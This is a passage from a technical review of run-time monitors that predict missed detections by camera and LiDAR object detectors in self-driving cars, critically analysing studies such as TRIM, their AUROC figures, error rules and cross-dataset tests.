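An alarm for a whole frame does not tell the planner where an object may have been missed. The car might slow down for an overlooked van parked far to the left, or fail to slow down enough for a child in front. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) estimates an error probability for each detected box, but this does not help locate missed objects, because they have no box.

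In *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to draw boxes around the cars that a detector had missed. This network uses only the camera image, so it works even when the detector's internals are secret. To train it, they ran the detector on labelled images and used the cars the detector missed as targets.

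Missed cars cover only about 2% of the pixels, which makes them hard to learn. The network therefore splits the task among three branches. One marks a rectangular area that should contain all the missed cars, the second marks the centre of each, and the third gives each one's height and width. During training, the errors of the second and third branches count only in the relevant parts of the image, so these branches do not spend most of their effort on sky and tarmac. The network minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

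L = 2.5 × L_area + 6 × L_centre + 0.5 × L_size

In use, it keeps every centre with a score above 0.5, draws a box of the predicted size around it and removes duplicates.

On KITTI, the network found 88.1% of the cars that the detector had missed, and 82.0% of its predictions were right. The choice of detector makes these figures, which are high for such a task, hard to interpret. The detector, SSD, was trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and not on KITTI, where it found only 35% of the cars. When about two thirds of the cars are missed, predicting the missed ones is much like detecting cars, and the second network had the advantage of training on KITTI. When Yang and colleagues combined the two networks' boxes, they found 89% of the cars. On nuScenes, a set of driving images from other cities, the gain in F1 was 8 percentage points, compared with 40 on KITTI. A good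 detector would miss fewer cars, and those would probably be harder to find, so a network that could still find them might as well serve as a second detector.

All the KITTI test images contained at least one missed car, so the figures do not measure how often the network would wrongly predict a missed car when the detector had found every car. On the road, that false-alarm rate determines how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

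Yang and colleagues also checked how many misses had an obvious cause, meaning that the car was at least 50 metres away, at most 25 pixels tall, largely hidden, or cut off by the edge of the image. For both detectors, more than 28% of misses had no such cause, and some of these cars were near and in full view. A monitor that checked only for these causes would therefore overlook more than a quarter of the misses. The two detectors also missed different cars in the same images.

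## Watching a LiDAR network over several frames

Many self-driving cars carry LiDAR as well as cameras, and the networks that detect road users in LiDAR scans also miss some of them. Yatbaz, Dianati and their colleagues adapted their camera monitors to these networks. They first examined which network layer to monitor, then restricted the monitor to the area near the car, and in 2026 extended it to use several consecutive scans.

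### What a LiDAR detector has to work with

Zendel (2023), in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, describes how a LiDAR emits a laser pulse and measures the time until its reflection returns. The distance follows from

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

so a reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from an object 30 metres away. Each reflection becomes one point in a 3D cloud. A camera records a value for every pixel, but a point cloud is empty wherever no pulse came back.

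The number of LiDAR points on an object falls with the square of its distance. Suppose a LiDAR's beams are 1 degree apart vertically and 0.2 degrees apart horizontally. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide reflects about 140 pulses at 10 metres, about 15 at 30 metres and 5 or 6 at 50 metres. If a parked van hides everything below the chest, as in the shopping street, the pedestrian at 30 metres reflects one row of about five pulses, or none if the visible part falls between two rows.

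A detector can easily mistake so few points for noise. In *HALO* (2025), a safety design for driverless racing cars, one detection method groups neighbouring points and reports an object only if the group is large enough, so it can miss a vehicle if an earlier filter leaves too few points. Some obstacles are too far away to appear in the LiDAR data at all, although radar can still detect them.

Neural detectors handle the emptiness by turning the point cloud into something like an image. *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) uses two common detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint. PointPillars divides the space around the car into vertical columns, and a small network summarises the points in each column. Seen from above, the columns form a grid, called a pseudo-image, which an ordinary image network can process. CenterPoint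 first finds the centres of objects and then works out their boxes. From above, a car covers as many grid cells at 50 metres as at 10, whereas in a camera image it shrinks with distance. But at 50 metres, far fewer of those cells contain points.

Like the input, the network's activations are sparse. Yatbaz and colleagues found that much less than 1% of the activations in the last layer of the backbone were non-zero. Their pruning method for cameras therefore has no effect here, because it sets activations below the 80th percentile to zero, and the 80th percentile is already zero.

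### Reading earlier layers

The team suspected that the last layer, which most camera monitors read, holds too little information about such sparse data. They trained the same kind of monitor, a ResNet-18, on activations from different depths. One version read the pseudo-image before it entered the backbone, another a middle layer, and a third the last layer. A combined version read all three after shrinking the larger grids to the size of the smallest. For comparison, they trained a monitor on the simple channel statistics that Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub had used for cameras.

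They tested PointPillars on KITTI and CenterPoint on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The table gives the AUROC for each test and the monitor's computing time per KITTI scan, both with a graphics card and with an ordinary processor.

| Monitor's input | KITTI | nuScenes | Graphics card | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-image | 0.842 | 0.920 | 11.5 ms | 54.3 ms |
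| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 2.0 ms | 9.4 ms |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 1.8 ms | 5.0 ms |
| All three combined | 0.831 | 0.929 | 2.0 ms | 4.9 ms |
| Simple statistics | 0.600 | 0.732 | not reported | not reported |

The pseudo-image and the middle layer both worked better as inputs than the last layer on both datasets. Because of its high resolution, the pseudo-image required about 36 billion arithmetic operations per scan, compared with 1.6 billion for the last layer. The middle layer gave most or all of the improvement with 3.7 billion operations, which makes it the more attractive choice.

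The combined monitor was as fast as the last-layer monitor because it shrank the large grids first. On nuScenes it also had the lowest false-alarm rate, 13.5%, compared with 20.5% for the middle-layer monitor. However, it missed 13.7% of the error frames, while the middle-layer monitor missed 9.4%, so part of the difference in false alarms came from the two operating at different thresholds.

### Watching only the area near the car

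All these monitors had to flag any missed object in the labelled scene, and a car two streets away counted as much as a pedestrian directly ahead. A month later, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues limited the task to an ellipse around the car in a follow-up study, *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024). They argued that distant objects seldom pose an immediate threat and that detectors often miss them because they are hidden or have too few LiDAR points.

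The ellipse reaches 30 metres ahead, 20 metres behind and 10 metres to either side. If *x* is the distance ahead of the car and *y* the distance to the side, both in metres, a point lies inside when

((x − 5) ÷ 25)² + (y ÷ 10)² ≤ 1

An error frame is a frame where the detector missed an object at least partly in this area. This restriction lowered the share of error frames from 63% to 33% on KITTI and from 98% to 75% on nuScenes.

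The 98% figure changes how to interpret the earlier AUROC of 0.933. If the error rule was the same, as the two papers' descriptions indicate, only about one nuScenes frame in fifty was error-free, and the monitor may have done well largely by recognising nearly empty streets. The rule is also strict, because a detection counts only if its IoU with the labelled box is above 0.7. For a pedestrian with a footprint of 60 by 60 centimetres, a box of exactly the right size that is 11 centimetres off has an IoU of 0.69, so the pedestrian counts as missed, even though an error that small wouldn't matter for planning the car's path.

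The researchers compared two ways of focusing the monitor. In the first, they removed all points outside the ellipse, ran the rest through a copy of the detector's backbone, and gave the monitor the activations from the copy's last layer. In the second, they gave the monitor the activations for the full scan and used only the training labels to indicate which errors mattered. The second way takes less computing because it doesn't need a copy of the backbone.

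| Data and monitor | AUROC | Missed-error rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, full scan | 0.835 | 0.293 | 0.192 |
| KITTI, cropped scan | 0.738 | 0.291 | 0.363 |
| KITTI, cropped scan, simple statistics | 0.619 | 0.938 | 0.035 |
| nuScenes, full scan | 0.770 | 0.379 | 0.212 |
| nuScenes, cropped scan | 0.809 | 0.135 | 0.467 |
| nuScenes, cropped scan, simple statistics | 0.732 | 0.193 | 0.518 |

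Cropping helped on nuScenes but hurt on KITTI, where it nearly doubled the false-alarm rate without catching more errors. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that KITTI's labels cover only the scene in front of the car, so a monitor has less irrelevant area to ignore. That may be the reason, but the study also used a different detector on each dataset, so the two effects can't be separated.

If the nuScenes test frames had the same 75% share of errors, the cropped-scan monitor raised an alarm on about 77% of frames, and about 85% of those alarms were correct. Raising an alarm on every frame would have been correct 75% of the time.

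The size of the ellipse is also open to question. Yatbaz and colleagues chose it because it gave the monitor its best results and because almost every frame then had one or two objects inside it, but they did not derive it from stopping distances. A car covers the 30 metres ahead in 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h, which is usually enough time to brake, but in 1.1 seconds at 100 km/h.

The team combined several layers with filtering in *Multi-layer self-assessment with filtering for 3D object detection in autonomous vehicles*, a December 2025 article in ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology. According to *TRIM*, the filtering works by object and directs the monitor towards missed objects. CORDIS's *Project Results* lists the article among the publications of EVENTS, the European Union project that funded the 2024 studies. The project's final summary on CORDIS also reports an AUROC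 of up to 0.958 on nuScenes for the University of Warwick's LiDAR monitoring, using a method it calls activation injection. The summary doesn't name a paper or an error rule for this figure, and such figures depend heavily on the rule, as the 98% above shows.

### How TRIM reads a sequence of scans

As a van gradually hides a pedestrian, each LiDAR scan contains fewer points on the pedestrian. A monitor that reads only one scan cannot detect that the scene is getting harder. Rahman's team had already used a sliding window of camera frames to estimate mAP, but Yatbaz and colleagues know of no LiDAR monitor before TRIM that used earlier frames. TRIM looks for patterns in how the network's activations change from frame to frame, whereas some consistency checks compare successive lists of objects.

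It works in five steps:

1. While CenterPoint processes a scan, TRIM copies the activations at three tap points. Block 0 of the backbone has 128 channels and a fine grid. Block 1 has 256 channels and a coarser grid. The neck, which follows the backbone and scales its features up again, also has 256.
2. For each channel *c*, TRIM computes five statistics over the grid: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles.
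3. It scales the numbers from each tap point to a common overall size, so that none dominates, and joins them into one list of 5 × (128 + 256 + 256) = 3,200 numbers.
4. A small temporal convolutional network reads the lists for the latest *T* scans. The network is causal, meaning that it uses only the current scan and earlier ones, as it would have to in a moving car.
5. The network outputs a probability that the detector has missed at least one object in the current scan.

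Replacing whole grids with statistics keeps the sequence small enough to process quickly, but it discards where in the scene something happened. Computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond per scan on a fast graphics card, and the best version of the temporal network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. These times leave out copying the activations and moving data between the two chips. Two of the five statistics, the percentiles, may contribute little, because both are zero in most channels if the activations are as sparse as the team found in 2024. TRIM's published tests do not separate the five statistics, so their individual value is unknown.

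The error rule uses the corridor described at the start, which extends 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side, and allows up to 3 metres between an object's detected and true positions. It covers eight kinds of road user, from pedestrians to trailers, and accepts any detection with a confidence score above 0.1. This is far more lenient than requiring an IoU of 0.7. The rule could even match a parked car's detection to a missed car beside it, and so not count the miss, if that detection had no better match.

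nuScenes scenes last 20 seconds and have labels for two frames a second. Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM on 560 scenes, tuned it on 140 and tested it on another 150, which hold the 6,019 frames and 918 error frames mentioned earlier. They trained each version three times with different random starting values, or seeds, and averaged the results.

Unlike in the team's 2024 camera study, TRIM and its detector were probably trained on the same data. TRIM's 700 training and tuning scenes match the size of the official nuScenes training set, on which a pretrained CenterPoint would normally have been trained. The overlap may matter little, since error frames made up 13.5% of the training frames and 15.3% of the test frames, but the kinds of errors could still differ.

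### What the earlier scans add

The table shows the test results. Its last column gives the false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of error frames.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score, one scan | 0.436 | 0.957 |
| Highest confidence score, four scans | 0.423 | 0.959 |
| Distance to similar error-free scans | 0.617 | 0.874 |
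| Three tap points, one scan | 0.679 | 0.826 |
| Three tap points, four scans | 0.692 | 0.827 |
| Blocks 0 and 1, one scan | 0.686 | 0.818 |
| Blocks 0 and 1, four scans | 0.704 | 0.759 |

The confidence baseline scores below chance, probably because scans with errors tend to be busier. Averaging over four scans pushes the score slightly further below chance. With the sign reversed, the two baselines would reach 0.564 and 0.577 just by tracking how busy the scene is. A plain count of detected objects might score higher still and would be a useful comparison for TRIM, but the study doesn't include one.

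The distance baseline needs no training. It compares a scan's 3,200 numbers with those of the 50 most similar error-free scans in the training data and treats a large distance as a sign of risk. Its AUROC of 0.617 shows that the statistics contain some information about errors, though the trained monitors extract more.

With Blocks 0 and 1, using four scans instead of one raises the AUROC by 0.018 and lowers the false-alarm rate at 95% recall by about six percentage points. Yatbaz and colleagues attribute the gain to the earlier scans because the two versions share their data, features and training settings. With all three tap points, the AUROC rises by 0.013 but the false-alarm rate at 95% recall does not change, so the benefit at high recall depends on the choice of layers.

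The gain of 0.018 is also small compared with the differences between groups of scenes. The best version's AUROC was 0.736 on the tuning scenes and 0.704 on the test scenes, a gap of 0.032 that the researchers attribute to the choice of scenes. Its AUROC varied by about 0.003 across the three seeds, but all three runs used the same 150 test scenes, so this variation doesn't show how the monitor would perform on other scenes. Both versions were tested on the same scenes, so the difference between them is more reliable than either score. Computing a confidence interval for that difference by resampling whole scenes would show whether the gain is larger than chance could explain.

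TRIM's AUROC is well below the 0.933 and 0.809 that the team reported for CenterPoint on nuScenes in 2024, but this does not make it a worse monitor. The share of frames with errors fell from 98% to 75% when the team narrowed the area, and then to 15% when they relaxed the matching rule. TRIM therefore has to detect a rare miss in a narrow strip, and much of what makes a scene look difficult lies outside that strip. When the team varied the tolerance between 1 and 4 metres, stricter matching raised the AUROC but hardly changed the false-alarm rate at 95% recall.

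### Layers, window and look-ahead

Yatbaz and colleagues tested every combination of the three tap points with four scans.

| Tap points | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 0.661 | 0.838 |
| Block 1 | 0.694 | 0.805 |
| Neck | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Blocks 0 and 1 | 0.704 | 0.759 |
| Block 0 and neck | 0.667 | 0.849 |
| Block 1 and neck | 0.685 | 0.831 |
| All three | 0.692 | 0.827 |

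Adding the neck to Block 1, or to both blocks, makes the monitor worse. The researchers conclude that early and middle backbone layers carry most of the useful information. This only partly fits the 2024 finding. CenterPoint's backbone has two blocks, so Block 0 appears to be what the 2024 study called the middle layer, and Block 1 the last layer. The middle layer did better in the 2024 study (0.933 compared with 0.892), but Block 1 does better in TRIM (0.694 compared with 0.661). Block 0's strength may lie in its fine grid, which the 2024 monitor read in full and TRIM reduces to five numbers per channel. The studies' different error rules could also explain the discrepancy.

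The researchers ran these comparisons on the test scenes, and the headline result of 0.704 is the best of the seven rows. The best score among several similar versions is usually partly due to chance, so a new set of scenes would probably give a slightly lower figure.

The window and look-ahead tests used all three tap points, so their figures start from a weaker monitor. In the look-ahead test, the monitor reads four scans and predicts whether the detector will miss an object in a later one.

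| Setting | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 scan | 0.679 | 0.826 |
| 2 scans (0.5 s) | 0.694 | 0.798 |
| 4 scans (1.5 s) | 0.692 | 0.827 |
| 6 scans (2.5 s) | 0.697 | 0.781 |
| 8 scans (3.5 s) | 0.697 | 0.774 |
| 4 scans, 0.5 s ahead | 0.697 | 0.799 |
| 4 scans, 1.0 s ahead | 0.690 | 0.803 |
| 4 scans, 1.5 s ahead | 0.687 | 0.822 |
| 4 scans, 2.5 s ahead | 0.668 | 0.871 |

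Most of the rise in AUROC comes from the second scan, and the next six add 0.003. Longer windows seem to reduce false alarms at high recall, although the four-scan version is an exception. If the monitor were following a pedestrian who slowly disappears behind a van, the improvement would probably be steadier over the first few seconds. The second scan may help partly because it averages out noise.

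TRIM predicts errors half a second ahead as well as it recognises current ones, but these results don't establish whether it can warn a car before an error starts. A detector that misses a pedestrian now will often still be missing the same pedestrian half a second later, and a crowded street stays crowded. The monitor can therefore score well on future frames by recognising an error that has already begun. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that persistent errors may contribute to the results and plan to test predictions of when an error starts.

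### What the alarms would be worth in a car

Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 were error frames and 5,101 were error-free. At 95% recall, the best version of TRIM detects 0.95 × 918 ≈ 872 of the error frames. At that recall, its false-alarm rate is 75.9%, so it also raises 0.759 × 5,101 ≈ 3,872 false alarms. The table shows the same calculation for other thresholds.

| Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Frames with an alarm | Precision | Errors among silent frames |
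|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 28% | 27% | 11% |
| 80% | 734 | 2,561 | 55% | 22% | 7% |
| 90% | 826 | 3,275 | 68% | 20% | 5% |
| 95% | 872 | 3,872 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The 150 test scenes amount to 50 minutes of driving. At 95% recall, TRIM would raise 77 false alarms a minute, even though it judged only two scans a second. The version that reads a single scan would raise about 300 more over the 50 minutes. At 50% recall, TRIM would still raise 24 false alarms a minute and would miss half of the error frames. Many of these alarms would merge into longer ones, but a car that slowed down for all of them would rarely drive normally.

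An alarm from TRIM is also weak evidence of an error. Errors occur in 15% of test frames, and at the threshold that gives 95% recall, an alarm raises the chance of an error only to 18%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the chance to about 4%, but this happens on only one frame in five.

These figures assume that the threshold gives exactly the intended recall. The researchers read the rates off the test results, so a developer who set the threshold on other recordings could get a different recall. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the best version's recall averaged 66% but varied by about 10 percentage points between seeds.

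Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that TRIM is a lightweight supervisory signal, not a standalone safety mechanism, and recommend combining its output with other evidence. The false-alarm rate rises steeply above 90% recall, and at 99% recall every version raises an alarm on more than nine in ten error-free frames.

At the 50% recall threshold, TRIM raises an alarm on 50% of error frames and 23.9% of error-free frames, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.1 (50 ÷ 23.9). Suppose another check, such as a comparison with the radar, has already put the chance of a missed object at 30%. An alarm from TRIM would raise it to 47%, which might justify slowing down. This holds only if the two checks make mistakes independently. If both simply react to crowded streets, the second alarm adds much less.

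## Testing a monitor on data from another place

All the monitors described so far were tested on new frames from the same dataset they were trained on. A car that crosses a border or drives into the night exposes its monitor to conditions missing from the training data. In their 2024 camera study, Yatbaz and colleagues trained monitors on KITTI and tested them on BDD100K, then did the reverse. Most of the monitors fell to about chance level.

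### Two very different datasets

| | KITTI | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Karlsruhe, Germany | several parts of the United States |
| Images | 7,481 with public labels | 100,000 |
| Image size in pixels | about 1,240 × 375 | 1,280 × 720 |
| Light and weather | daytime, mostly dry | day and night, many kinds of weather |
| Cyclists | one label for rider and bicycle | separate labels |
| Share of error frames | 7% to 9% | about half |

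The last row uses the 2024 study's rule, which counts a frame as an error if its mAP is below 0.5. In their preliminary study, Yatbaz and colleagues found about ten error-free frames for every error frame on KITTI, but no significant imbalance on BDD100K.

Detectors also have trouble with data from another place. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026), a detector trained on Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes, performed well on daylight city scenes from BDD100K but worse at night and in glare, when a monitor is most needed.

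### The collapse

Each cell gives the AUROC, then the missed-error rate. The cascaded monitor combines several backbone layers and is adapted from an earlier design by Rahman's team. The directions are as printed in the study, but some are probably wrong, as explained below.

| Trained on → tested on, detector | Simple statistics | Raw activations | Pruned activations | Cascaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
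| BDD100K → KITTI, FCOS | 0.614 / 0.239 | 0.361 / 0.999 | 0.474 / 0.000 | 0.500 / 0.000 |
| BDD100K → KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.585 / 0.863 | 0.483 / 0.999 | 0.640 / 0.009 | 0.332 / 0.852 |
| BDD100K → KITTI, YOLOv8 | 0.673 / 0.317 | 0.593 / 0.000 | 0.535 / 0.479 | not tested |
| KITTI → BDD100K, FCOS | 0.575 / 0.020 | 0.378 / 0.000 | 0.500 / 0.000 | 0.413 / 0.000 |
| KITTI → BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.657 / 0.131 | 0.516 / 0.907 | 0.433 / 0.010 | 0.433 / 0.944 |
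| KITTI → BDD100K, YOLOv8 | 0.525 / 0.621 | 0.503 / 0.000 | 0.516 / 0.128 | not tested |

With FCOS and Faster R-CNN, the simple statistics had an AUROC between 0.575 and 0.657 on the new data, while raw activations scored 0.361 to 0.516. Both kinds of monitor had scored between 0.76 and 0.84 with these detectors on their original datasets. With YOLOv8, scores on the new data ranged from 0.503 to 0.673. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that only the simple statistics retain some of their ability. Even at 0.657, the monitor ranks about one in three pairs of frames in the wrong order.

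### How to read such a table

A missed-error rate of zero looks ideal. But if a monitor catches every error with a false-alarm rate of *x*, its curve of recall against false alarms stays at full height from *x* to 1, so the area under it is at least 1 − *x*. Therefore

false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − AUROC

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.5 raises an alarm on at least half of the error-free frames. In practice, an AUROC of 0.5 with this many false alarms nearly always means that the monitor flags every frame.

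Reversing the scores of the monitor with an AUROC of 0.361 would raise its AUROC to 0.639, slightly better than the simple statistics in the same row. So the activations still held some information, but a developer without labels from the new place would not know to reverse the scores.

The study also reports F1 scores, and these need more care because F1 can be averaged in several ways. Let *p* be the share of error frames. For a monitor that flags every frame, the F1 score is

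- 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*) if it covers error frames only,
- *p* ÷ (1 + *p*) if it is the plain average over error frames and error-free frames,
- *p* if it pools all the decisions, which makes it the same as accuracy.

KITTI's test set has 1,496 images, of which 98 (a proportion of 0.0655) are error frames for FCOS. A monitor that flagged every frame would have an F1 of 0.123 for the error class, 0.061 averaged over both classes, or 0.0655 if micro-averaged, which is the same as accuracy. In the row listed as a test of FCOS on BDD100K, the F1 for both raw activations and the cascaded monitor is 0.0655. Those two monitors therefore flagged every frame, and their reported F1 is accuracy. The frames also seem to have come from KITTI rather than BDD100K.

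Other entries are further evidence of swapped labels. In the Faster R-CNN row listed as a test on BDD100K, three of the missed-error rates equal 14/107, 97/107 and 101/107, and 107 is the number of KITTI error frames for that detector. The rates of 0.999 in the rows listed as tests on KITTI would require far more error frames than KITTI's test part has. The labels for the two directions were probably swapped for the simple statistics, the raw activations and the cascaded monitor with these two detectors. The pruned monitor's rows seem to be labeled correctly, but its F1 scores fit the plain average instead of accuracy.

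The exchange doesn't affect the ranges above, since the monitors did badly in both directions. But it makes the table unreliable for deciding which direction is easier or for comparing F1 scores across monitors. For example, the raw-activation monitor for Faster R-CNN has an F1 of 0.863 in one row, even though it misses 91% of the errors there. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right on 93% of those frames.

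### The monitor moved, but the detector probably did not

The counts of 98 and 107 are the same as in the home test on KITTI. A detector trained on American images would have missed different objects in Karlsruhe, which would almost certainly have changed the number of error frames. So Yatbaz and colleagues seem to have kept the locally trained detector and taken only the monitor from the other dataset.

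This test is harder in one respect than what a car would face, because the monitor had to use activations from a detector it was not trained on. Both detectors started from the same pretrained backbone, but further training may have changed what each channel responds to. A real car in a new place would still have the detector its monitor was trained on.

In 2021, Rahman's team had tested the detector and monitor together on data from another place, using Faster R-CNN and the same simple statistics. The table gives the monitor's AUROC, with the detector's mAP in brackets.

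| Trained on → tested on | Small backbone | Large backbone |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI → KITTI | 0.902 (0.292) | 0.846 (0.377) |
| KITTI → BDD100K | 0.856 (0.130) | 0.825 (0.182) |
| BDD100K → BDD100K | 0.820 (0.331) | 0.795 (0.499) |
| BDD100K → KITTI | 0.696 (0.200) | 0.587 (0.259) |

The monitors trained in Karlsruhe did better on American roads than the monitors trained on those roads, but they were judging a different and much weaker detector, whose mAP had fallen by more than half. One plausible reason for the high AUROC is that a detector trained in daylight fails badly at night, and a dark image is easy to recognise. Features from a network trained only to recognise types of scenes reached 0.837 with the small backbone, which fits this idea, but only 0.637 with the large one, so recognising the scene is probably not the whole explanation.

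In the other direction, the AUROC with the large backbone was 0.587, close to chance. The team reports that this monitor caught 81.4% of the error frames, more than either monitor with that backbone caught on data from the place where it was trained, and interprets such figures as a sign that the monitor becomes more useful in a new place. But if the ROC curve has the usual bowed shape, catching that many errors at this AUROC means a false-alarm rate of at least 64%.

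### What might explain the failure

The AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how common errors are, as long as the kinds of error stay the same. Therefore, neither a threshold poorly suited to the new data nor a change in how often errors occurred explains the collapse in the 2024 study. A new threshold would not have helped a monitor with an AUROC of 0.5.

The remaining explanations could all lower the AUROC, and the experiment changed everything at once:

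- New streets, cameras, light and weather produce different activations.
- The activations came from a differently trained detector.
- The labels follow other rules, so the same mistake may not make an error frame in both datasets.
- The monitor had learned a regularity that holds only in the first place.

Ferreira and colleagues define a distributional shift as a change in the inputs while the way of generating labels stays the same. Moving from KITTI to BDD100K changes both, so it falls outside this definition. For example, in the 2024 study, a missed cyclist lowers the vehicle score on KITTI. BDD100K labels the rider separately, so the same miss there would probably also lower the score for people.

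The object count from 2021 is an example of the fourth. A low count was an excellent warning sign on KITTI but a weak one on BDD100K, and its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.62 when it was transferred between the datasets. A monitor that relied on this sign in Karlsruhe, where KITTI was recorded, would have lost most of its ability to detect errors elsewhere, even if every activation still meant the same thing.

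The best choice of layers may also depend on the dataset. Keser and Knoll's monitor favoured a deeper layer on BDD100K than on KITTI, which they suggest may be because BDD100K varies more in weather and light. They describe their method as generalising beyond KITTI, but they trained a separate monitor for each dataset. Their results are evidence that the method works on both datasets, but they don't show whether a monitor trained on one would work on the other.

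### Why the detector and its monitor can fail together

A monitor can only learn from the failures in its training frames. Suppose a developer trains a detector on daytime images from one city, then trains a monitor on the mistakes the detector makes on other daytime images from that city. Those mistakes will mostly involve distant, small or half-hidden objects. The monitor's training frames will include no cases where the detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing at night.

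When the car later drives in the dark, the detector may start missing pedestrians. The monitor's training included no examples of the activations that occur when this happens, so its risk score could just as easily stay low as go up. Yatbaz and colleagues held back some images from the detector's training, but this does not solve the problem because those images come from the same place and conditions as the rest.

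In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) used a different dataset for each step, drawing on three: KITTI, BDD100K and Waymo's driving videos. They trained a detector on KITTI or BDD100K, ran it on a second dataset to collect failures for training the monitor, and tested the monitor on the remaining one. The monitor learned from mistakes the detector made in an unfamiliar place and had to recognise its mistakes in another.

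This monitor, the original cascaded design, read ten consecutive frames and predicted whether the mAP over all ten was below 0.4. Its AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.929 across four combinations of datasets and two detectors. Two other monitors, one that read only the last layer and one that read only the detector's output, scored between 0.528 and 0.746.

The version that Yatbaz and colleagues adapted scored between 0.332 and 0.500 when tested on data from another place, so the design alone cannot explain the good results of 2020. The original monitor kept the same detector throughout and was trained on errors from a second place. Its task was also easier in some ways, because it judged ten frames together and the researchers removed objects less than 25 pixels wide or high. They also added artificial fog, snow and rain to the training images. No test has varied these differences one at a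 time, so it is unknown how much the second dataset contributed.

The exact figures from 2020 may also be unreliable. For one combination with the detector RetinaNet, Rahman and colleagues report a recall of 95.3% at a false-alarm rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 10.9% at a recall of 95%, which can't both be true of the same curve.

A monitor can also become less useful on new data even when the detector performs as well as before. Zimmermann and colleagues used their monitor to reject images in which the detector had probably missed a person, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On ordinary photographs, the share of people found in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. On photographs with unusual weather, it rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The detector did slightly better on the weather images before any rejection, yet the monitor reduced the share of people missed by only 15.6%, compared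 with 56.6% on the ordinary ones. The researchers call the weather result close to the ordinary one, but that is true only of the detector's performance before rejection.

### What a sound test needs

The first requirement is to count the perception errors a monitor catches rather than the unfamiliar images it recognises. A monitor that flagged every frame from a new country would detect unfamiliar images perfectly, but half of its alarms on BDD100K would be false because perception had made no error. Guérin and colleagues, who want monitors judged by the errors they catch, warn that very good results at recognising unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

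The test place should also be new to both the detector and the monitor, because a car would take both there together. Ideally the monitor is trained on data from a third place, as in the 2020 study. All the datasets need the same labelling rules, or the test cannot separate the effect of new roads from the effect of different annotators. A second monitor, trained in the new place for the same detector, would be a useful reference. If only the second monitor does well, the detector's activations there still contain the information needed to recognise errors, and the first monitor has failed to generalise. If both do badly, the errors there may be hard to recognise.

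Developers also have to fix the threshold before they see any labels from the new place. They can then report the missed-error rate and false-alarm rate at that threshold, along with the AUROC. If the rates are bad but the AUROC is good, recalibration might be enough. If the AUROC has also dropped sharply, the monitor needs different features or training data.

Finally, testers should report results separately for each condition, because a single average over BDD100K could hide that a monitor works by day but fails at night. Ferreira and colleagues argue that a monitor may catch errors well under one threat and poorly under another, so testers should include every threat that a safety analysis has identified, such as sensor faults and snow.

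Splitting a single dataset can also help to separate the causes of a drop in performance. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) studied shift in a detector using training sets built from BDD100K with different mixtures of day and night images, such as 40,000 day and no night, or 35,000 day and 5,000 night. A monitor could be tested the same way. The country and the labelling rules would stay the same, so a drop in AUROC would have much more to do with light.

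Each condition also needs enough error frames. If a monitor misses 10 of the 98 error frames that FCOS produced on KITTI, its measured missed-error rate is about 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 18%. If it misses one of only ten error frames from rainy nights, the measured rate is also 10%, but the plausible range is about 2% to 40%.

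## Setting the alarm threshold for fog, rain, snow and night

Developers usually set a detector's confidence threshold and its monitor's alarm threshold once, using labelled images that mostly show good weather. If fog lowers a pedestrian's confidence score from 0.6 to 0.2, a detector with a threshold of 0.3 discards the detection. Several research groups have therefore tried to adjust the threshold to the weather or image quality.

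### What weather does to an image

Fog scatters light. The camera receives less light from a distant object and more stray light from the air in between. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, adds artificial fog to clear photographs with a formula of this form:

I′ = I × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × d)

I is a pixel's brightness without fog, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. Suppose β is 0.03 per metre and a coat of brightness 40 is in front of a wall of brightness 100. The difference in brightness shrinks from 60 without fog to 24 at 30 metres and 10 at 60 metres.

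The survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) reports that rain, snow and hail make the brightness fluctuate and hide the edges of objects, and that snow or ice can cover the lens completely. At night, fog also reflects light back into the camera. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists the sun, oncoming headlights, and light reflected off snow and ice as sources of glare. In darkness the camera collects little light, and brightening the image amplifies its noise.

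### Accuracy can halve while confidence looks the same

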